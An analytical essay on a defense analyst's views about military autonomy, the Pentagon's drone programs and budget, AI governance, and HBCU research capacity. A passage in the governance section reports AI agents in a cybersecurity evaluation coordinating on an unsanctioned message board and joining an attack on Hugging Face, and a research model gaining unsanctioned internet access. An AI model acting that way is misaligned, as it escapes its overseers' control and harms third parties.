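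When the 24 months ended in August 2025, the Pentagon had reportedly fielded hundreds of systems, not thousands. According to Defense One (2026), the program was "limping along" by 2025 without steady funding or a permanent home in the department, and members of Congress were criticizing its stalled progress. The Pentagon dissolved the program late that year and moved its work to a new team, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

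The lack of a permanent home supports Riddick's view that some office had to be responsible for delivery over the long term. But he was wrong to plan on bringing CDAO in "following a successful two-year Replicator effort." Replicator needed a lasting institution during those two years, and his plan did not cover what to do if the effort failed. The shortfall is weaker evidence for his shared platform. Missing software infrastructure may have slowed the program, but Defense One explains the shortfall in terms of money and organization.

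### The $54.6 billion request

DAWG began with $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the Trump administration requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. DefenseScoop traced the figure to the Pentagon's budget documents, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described the increase as the largest in one year for any defense program or office.

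DAWG itself would spend less on autonomy than the headline number suggests. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said the services would help carry out many of the programs, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). He called DAWG a "pathfinder" that tests companies' systems and software for coordinating them. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of the request covered "all unmanned efforts," including training and maintenance. The budget documents describe about $54 billion in spending on "autonomous and remotely operated systems," so some of the money would buy remotely operated drones, the kind Riddick called only a foretaste.

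The documents classify DAWG's $54.6 billion as research, development and testing money, which seems odd for a plan to buy in bulk. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney defended the choice by saying that drone technology now changes "in a timeframe of weeks." Research money can pay for equipment, he said, but typically not for a large quantity of one item. This makes designs easier to change, but it also makes it harder to give a factory the large, steady orders that would justify expanding it.

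Changing designs every few weeks also makes testing harder. If a company updates its software every two weeks and a full field trial takes six, the results apply to a version that is three updates old by the time soldiers read them. Riddick's shared testing tools would help because developers could rerun a standard set of simulated tests on each update. The tools wouldn't replace field trials, and the administration wants to cut the Pentagon's operational test office while it speeds up purchases.

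Congress may never approve most of the money. The administration put only $1 billion of DAWG's request in the regular budget. It sought the other $53.6 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline Fact Sheet* (2026) lists $350 billion in total defense money to be raised that way. Defense Daily quoted Senator Mitch McConnell as saying it was "safe to conclude" that there would be no reconciliation bill. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* lists $1 billion for DAWG in the House bill. That would be more than four times the previous year's funding but less than 2% of the full request.

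In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee objected to the method, arguing that one-time money gives companies no stable reason to invest in production. It added that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's defense funds. Replicator also lacked consistent funding, so a single huge payment could repeat the problem on a larger scale.

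In September 2026 DAWG's director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, said he feared losing momentum if Congress provided no funding, as reported in Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026). Marks described a Special Forces exercise that used six to eight drone systems, each requiring different skills. He wanted to pick one or two and make them standard.

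Riddick had seen the same kind of duplication among developers, but he didn't want CDAO to set new standards. Marks's approach spares soldiers from learning eight sets of controls, but it risks tying them to a design that is out of date within months. Common controls for several models might reduce that risk. Marks said all of DAWG's systems are classified, so outsiders can't tell how many it has delivered or how autonomous they are.

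### Which office leads now

Hegseth gave the job not to CDAO but to Project Agincourt, a team that is preparing the new Autonomous Warfare Command. Owen West, who took leave from running DIU, leads the team with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, and both report directly to Hegseth. The command is supposed to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to the internal memo that Vincent obtained. The memo sets deadlines of December 31 for consulting Congress about powers to buy equipment and January 7 for nominating a commander.

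Hegseth's reasoning is close to Riddick's. He promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" and to let soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs adapt weapons together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone operations*). This addresses the divide between developers, buyers and users that Riddick described in 2023. But Hegseth chose a four-star military command, which is far more powerful than a data office offering shared tools. The command may be able to make the services cooperate, but it could also leave them waiting in line, as they feared.

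The Senate Armed Services Committee had already backed a separate command for robotic systems in June, with special powers over testing and limited powers to buy, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). Defense One (2026) reported that a committee aide expected the command to hand the job of preparing unmanned forces back to the services "sometime in the future." A new unified command needs Congress's authorization, but Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if no law passes, according to the memo.

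In these accounts, no one is responsible for providing the shared data stores and testing tools that Riddick considered most important. The command could still provide them or ask CDAO to. Otherwise, the Pentagon will have fixed the chain of command but left each program to build its own software infrastructure.

### When the supplier sets limits

Riddick's plan relied heavily on commercial firms. He wanted buyers to write requirements that let companies offer their full capability, and he credited small firms and startups with innovations "from Starlink to Switchblades to commercial imagery." The first two examples fit less well, because SpaceX, which runs Starlink, was already a major Pentagon contractor, and Switchblade is an attack drone designed for the US military. He worried about the government restricting its suppliers, but the article doesn't discuss suppliers that want to place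 limits on the government.

That happened in 2026 with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), news reports had described the military using Claude through the Maven Smart System, a data and targeting program, in the Iran war and in Operation Absolute Resolve in Venezuela. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

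The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A federal appeals court accepted this argument on September 25 and upheld the designation by two votes to one. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

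The government's worry is reasonable, since a commander can't easily plan to rely on software that its maker might alter. But removing a supplier's limits doesn't make a model reliable enough for a weapon, and the supplier may know the model's weaknesses better than the buyer does.

Riddick's platform could make such disputes less damaging if the government owned the data and the tests, because a program could then try another company's model on the same tasks. But if the platform depended on one company's tools, losing that company could stall every program at once.

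## AI governance, innovation and technical talent

Riddick wanted the Pentagon to field autonomous systems faster, and he worried that AI regulation could get in the way. He made this argument in "Balancing AI Governance with Opportunity," a late 2023 commentary that CSET lists among his work. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety that October 30. Riddick asked whether the government could apply standards and safeguards in a way that also stimulated innovation.

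### Riddick's case for balance

The argument in the CSET commentary runs roughly as follows:

- The AI policy debate has three main camps, and all of them stress threats. Progressives focus on social harms, "longtermists" on human extinction and "AI hawks" on national security.
- Each camp's concerns ultimately lead to some kind of regulation.
- Regulation can hold back innovation, including the commercial technology the Pentagon wants to buy.
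- Talk of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in virtually every field, can distract policymakers from nearer problems of safety and security.
- Warnings about extinction may put students off AI when the country needs more of them.

Riddick concludes that "perhaps the best measure" of a proposal is the opportunity it preserves. He calls action on governance "critically needed" and doesn't name any part of Biden's order that he would remove, so he isn't arguing against regulation. But if his measure is taken literally, having no rules at all would be best, because almost any rule closes off some opportunity. Proposals also need to be judged by the harm they would prevent, and Riddick doesn't explain how to weigh that against lost opportunity.

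Riddick took the division into camps from another article, and it is too neat. He relies heavily on Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, who argues from national security yet calls generative AI a "national security lifeline."

Biden's order also shows that a governance document can do more than impose restrictions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023), the order directed the Pentagon to try using AI to find and fix flaws in government software, and to report on gaps in its AI talent. It also directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results. One analyst thought that bad results might deter the Pentagon from buying a model. Riddick might see that as a drawback of regulation, but a buyer would presumably want to know about bad results.

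President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Riddick had warned that policy could swing too far and that correcting it would be slow and expensive. This correction required only the president's signature, although a law would have been harder to undo.

### Long-term and near-term risks

Riddick's concern about attention is plausible for Congress, which has limited time and few technical staff, but there is less evidence for it in public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three survey experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms. Legislators may behave differently, though Biden's order addressed both discrimination and the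 most powerful models.

It also isn't obvious that a focus on extreme risks stifles innovation. CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* argues nearly the opposite. It criticizes the European Union's AI Act for regulating many ordinary uses, arguing that this will likely limit AI's benefits while doing little about catastrophe. A rule covering only a few frontier developers could cost most companies less than a broad rule about hiring software or cameras.

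Riddick's description of concerns about superintelligence as "hypothetical" has held up only in part. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access.

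Riddick was skeptical of forecasts that put superintelligence as little as five years away, and those five years don't end until late 2028. But AI agents have already gotten out of their developers' control, and none of these systems was superintelligent. The Hugging Face attack was also an ordinary security breach, so the same containment measures would serve people worried about either loss of control or conventional security.

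The heads of the leading laboratories now publicly take the longer-term danger seriously. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Their support doesn't prove the danger is real, since large companies can benefit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's later plan "regulatory capture." Still, the commentary treated alarm about superintelligence mainly as a drag on the industry, and by 2026 much of that alarm came from the industry's own leaders.

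### Why students leave computing

Riddick cited a social media post by Andrew Ng, a well-known machine learning researcher, as evidence that extinction warnings deter students. Ng suggested that young people were avoiding AI for fear of contributing to human extinction.

US undergraduate enrollment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in fall 2026, according to *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, 2026). Over two years, enrollment has fallen by 18% in undergraduate programs and 27% in graduate programs. The press mostly blames AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs.

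Job prospects are a simpler explanation for the drop in enrollment than fear of extinction, though fear may have played some part, since enrollment figures don't record students' motives. If job prospects are the main cause, toning down the warnings would do little to bring students back, and Riddick's goal of a larger AI workforce depends more on whether graduates can find work.

### The cost of delay

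A defender of Riddick could accept all of this and still object to slowing down, because China might not slow down too. Amodei's November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. If American laboratories were six months ahead and only they observed a 90-day wait, they would lose half their lead, and a second wait would use up the rest. The Pentagon could then face an enemy with better targeting software or cyber tools.

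Badly drafted rules are another concern. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits. Reason magazine argued that the bill would criminalize AI already in use. That outcome would be close to what Riddick feared in 2023, though the bill has not become law.

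Estimates of how much of its lead the US would lose by slowing down assume that China's progress doesn't depend on America's. US officials accuse Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones, and one official told Reuters (2026) that Washington sees this as the main reason the gap has narrowed. People familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. To the extent that it matters, slower American progress would slow China too. More than 1,100 AI company employees have asked Washington to back an international effort on pacing AI development. If China took part, the US would not be slowing down alone.

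The best argument for Riddick's position is that delay is harmful, but that is a better reason for short, well-targeted rules and negotiation with China than for having no rules. The clearest case so far of the Pentagon turning away a leading commercial model came from its own dispute with Anthropic, not from safety regulation.

### The shortage of scientists and engineers

Riddick's own answer to China is mostly about people. In Defense One's *To compete with China in STEM, Pentagon should invest in HBCUs* (2023), he compared the two countries' output of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). China produced roughly 1.6 million STEM bachelor's graduates in 2019, and the United States just under 450,000. He expected China to reach 77,000 STEM doctorates a year by 2025, against about 40,000 in the United States. (A policy brief he co-wrote in 2025 puts China's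 bachelor's figure at 1.9 million for the same year.)

China has about four times as many people as the United States, so the two countries are roughly level in bachelor's degrees per head, and the United States is ahead in doctorates per head. Totals may matter more in a military competition. The United States is at a greater disadvantage in defense work, which often requires citizenship. *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (2021), the CSET study behind the doctoral forecast, puts China's advantage at more than three to one if the American count leaves out international students.

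Riddick saw historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs) as an underused source of technical talent. They make up 3% of American colleges but award 25% of the STEM bachelor's degrees that Black students earn. Yet the Pentagon spent about $20 million on research capacity across all HBCUs in 2021, out of $7.4 billion for university science and engineering.

In *Different makes us stronger*, published in DefenseScoop in July 2024, Riddick called American diversity a "strategic asset." He wrote that women earn 60% of US degrees but only 40% of STEM degrees and a quarter of AI degrees. He called bans on campus diversity programs "misguided, to say the least," but conceded that some programs needed fixing. He offered Pittsburgh's Lawrenceville neighborhood as a model for poorer areas. Carnegie Mellon University opened a robotics center there around 1994, and an industry grew around it.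 The example is encouraging, but few poor neighborhoods have a university like Carnegie Mellon to open such a center.

HBCUs can't close the gap with China in STEM doctorates by themselves. *Top-Tier Research Status for HBCUs* (Riddick and Oliss, 2025) reports that nine of the leading HBCUs together awarded about 120 STEM doctorates in 2021. Ten times as many would still be a small fraction of the 37,000 gap. HBCUs contribute more through graduates who earn doctorates elsewhere. Almost 30% of Black science and engineering PhDs started at an HBCU. The better case for investing in HBCUs is that the Pentagon would gain capable researchers and laboratories it now mostly overlooks.

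### Howard and the R1 thresholds

In Section 223 of the 2023 defense authorization act, Congress authorized a ten-year program to help HBCUs and other minority-serving institutions reach R1, the top research category in the Carnegie Classification of US universities. It also told the Pentagon to set "measurable milestones," after a National Academies study found that the department couldn't tell how well its earlier spending had worked.

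Carnegie then replaced its ten-factor formula, which included research staff and doctorates by field, with two requirements. Since 2025, an R1 university has needed at least $50 million in annual research spending and 70 research doctorates a year, in any subject. The U.S. Department of Education's *2025 HBCU Carnegie Classifications* (2025) lists 187 R1 universities, up from 146, and Howard is the only HBCU among them.

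| Howard University | Research spending | Research doctorates |
|---|---|---|
| R1 threshold | $50 million | 70 |
| 2021 | $52.4 million | 103 |
| Fiscal 2023 | just under $85 million | 96 |

In 2021, Howard University exceeded the R1 spending threshold by 5% and the doctorate threshold by 47%, based on figures from Riddick and Oliss. By 2023, Howard's own figures put it 70% above the spending threshold and 37% above the doctorate threshold. Its spending reached $101.8 million in fiscal 2024, according to HBCU Money (2026). Howard's spending is now well above the threshold, but the university would lose R1 status if it awarded about 27 fewer doctorates a year than in 2023.

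Howard held the R1 label from 1987 until Carnegie changed its criteria in 2005, as Riddick noted in an earlier CSET post. Many news reports therefore erred in calling it the first HBCU to reach R1. Section 223 did not cause Howard's return to R1, because Howard passed both thresholds in 2021, before Congress wrote the law.

Riddick expected North Carolina A&T to be next. He holds degrees from both universities, though anyone can check his forecasts against public data. He has moved his predicted date from 2025–26 to 2026–27 and then to 2028. *Top-Tier Research at HBCUs Beyond 2025* (Riddick and Oliss, 2025) reports that in 2023 the university passed the spending threshold but narrowly missed the one for doctorates. Riddick and Oliss think Morgan State could follow between 2028 and 2030.

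### What R1 status leaves out

Only 24% of Howard's 2021 doctorates were in STEM, or about 25 people. North Carolina A&T, which missed the threshold, awarded fewer doctorates overall, 64, but 54% were in STEM, or about 35 people, which matters to an office that needs engineers.

Times Higher Education's *R1* (2023) reported predictions that the simpler test would make the label less meaningful. The new test is less informative for defense, since a university could pass it without awarding any engineering doctorates. Still, R1 status helps attract faculty and grants, and it gives university presidents a goal they already care about.

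Riddick and Oliss urge Congress and the Pentagon to revisit Section 223, and advise HBCUs to raise the STEM share of their doctorates to at least 33%, and eventually 45%. A target for the number of STEM doctorates would be better, because a university can raise the share without training more scientists. Howard could reach 33% by adding about 14 STEM doctorates a year, or by cutting 28 in other fields. If it reached 45% through cuts alone, it would have about 55 doctorates in total and lose R1 status.

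The mix of subjects also complicates the claim that HBCUs "overperform." Tufts University spent $225 million on research in 2021 and awarded 115 doctorates, nearly four times as much per doctorate as Howard. But 61% of Tufts's doctorates were in STEM, where research costs more. Per STEM doctorate, Tufts spent about $3.2 million and Howard $2.1 million, so Howard still looks efficient, but by a much smaller margin.

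More useful milestones for the Pentagon would include researchers eligible for security clearances, laboratories that can handle classified work, and projects that a military service has put to use. With the last milestone, the Pentagon would judge universities by what they deliver, which is the standard Riddick set for the Pentagon itself.

### The tactical autonomy center

Howard also leads a research center in Riddick's field. In January 2023 the Air Force awarded the university a five-year contract worth up to $90 million to run what is now the Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy, which draws on researchers from nine institutions. The institute is a university-affiliated research center, a type of laboratory that has a long-term relationship with the Pentagon. It is probably the center for which Riddick supplied analysis as Principal Director.

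The $90 million is a ceiling. The Air Force committed $2.95 million in the first order, according to ExecutiveGov, so the center can explain little of the $32 million rise in Howard's research spending between 2021 and fiscal 2023. Bdpatoday (2023) reported that the work is scheduled to end on January 31, 2028.

Some of its research addresses problems Riddick raised at the Army laboratory. In October 2025 its researchers presented a conference paper on software that passes data among uncrewed aircraft, using a networking method designed for links that drop out. The engineering is worthwhile, but the software is still far from being a system that a squadron can use.

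### Federal policy since 2025

The Trump administration has cut some of the funding that Riddick's plan relies on while starting the program he asked for. In September 2025 the Center for American Progress described canceled federal grants at HBCUs, including one that helped Prairie View A&M students finish STEM degrees. North Carolina A&T won $96.2 million in research awards in fiscal 2025 despite $24 million in terminated federal funding, according to PreMiEr's *NC A&T Faculty Earn Nearly $96.2 Million in Research Funding for FY2025* (2025).

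In February 2026, more than three years after Congress passed Section 223, the Pentagon opened a pilot to carry it out. The Department of War's *Pilot Program to Increase Research Capacity at Historically Black Colleges and Universities* (2026) offers about $50 million for five grants of up to $2 million a year each. The Army Research Laboratory, Riddick's former employer, administers it. Riddick had defended HBCU funding for its contributions to both diversity and defense research. The research argument seems to have remained more persuasive under an administration that has ended federal diversity programs.

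North Carolina A&T won one of the first grants, for work on AI, autonomy, cyber defense and quantum systems (Crockett, 2026, *Inaugural $10M DoW Grant to Enhance University, Defense Research Capacity*). The project also aims to increase the university's capacity for classified research (Kumar, 2026, *Indian American professor leads $10M AI defense research project*).

The university already spends enough for R1 but needs to award more doctorates. If a doctoral student costs $80,000 a year and takes five years to finish, $2 million a year would support 25 students and produce about five doctorates annually. That could be enough to cross the threshold, but students who started in 2026 would mostly graduate after the 2028 classification. The grant would help sooner if it kept current students from dropping out.

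Prairie View A&M has much further to go. In 2021 it spent $17.6 million on research and awarded 17 doctorates. It won a similar $9.9 million defense grant in September 2026 and plans new doctoral programs in computer science and mechanical engineering, according to the university's *PVAMU awarded nearly $10 million to advance artificial intelligence for national defense* (2026). An extra $2 million a year would close about 6% of its spending gap.

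The pilot also excludes universities that already have R1 status. That directs money to those still seeking it, but Howard can't apply, and North Carolina A&T would be ineligible for a similar grant once it reached R1. Riddick and Oliss had stressed that keeping R1 status would take as much planning as reaching it.

Riddick and Oliss want HBCUs to depend less on Washington by covering 30% of research spending from their own funds. At the $50 million threshold, that is $15 million a year. An endowment paying out 4% annually would need $375 million set aside for research alone. Morgan State, which relies heavily on federal money, spent $390,000 of its own money on research in 2021. They accept that building endowments will take a long time and suggest state funding in the meantime, as North Dakota has provided for its universities.
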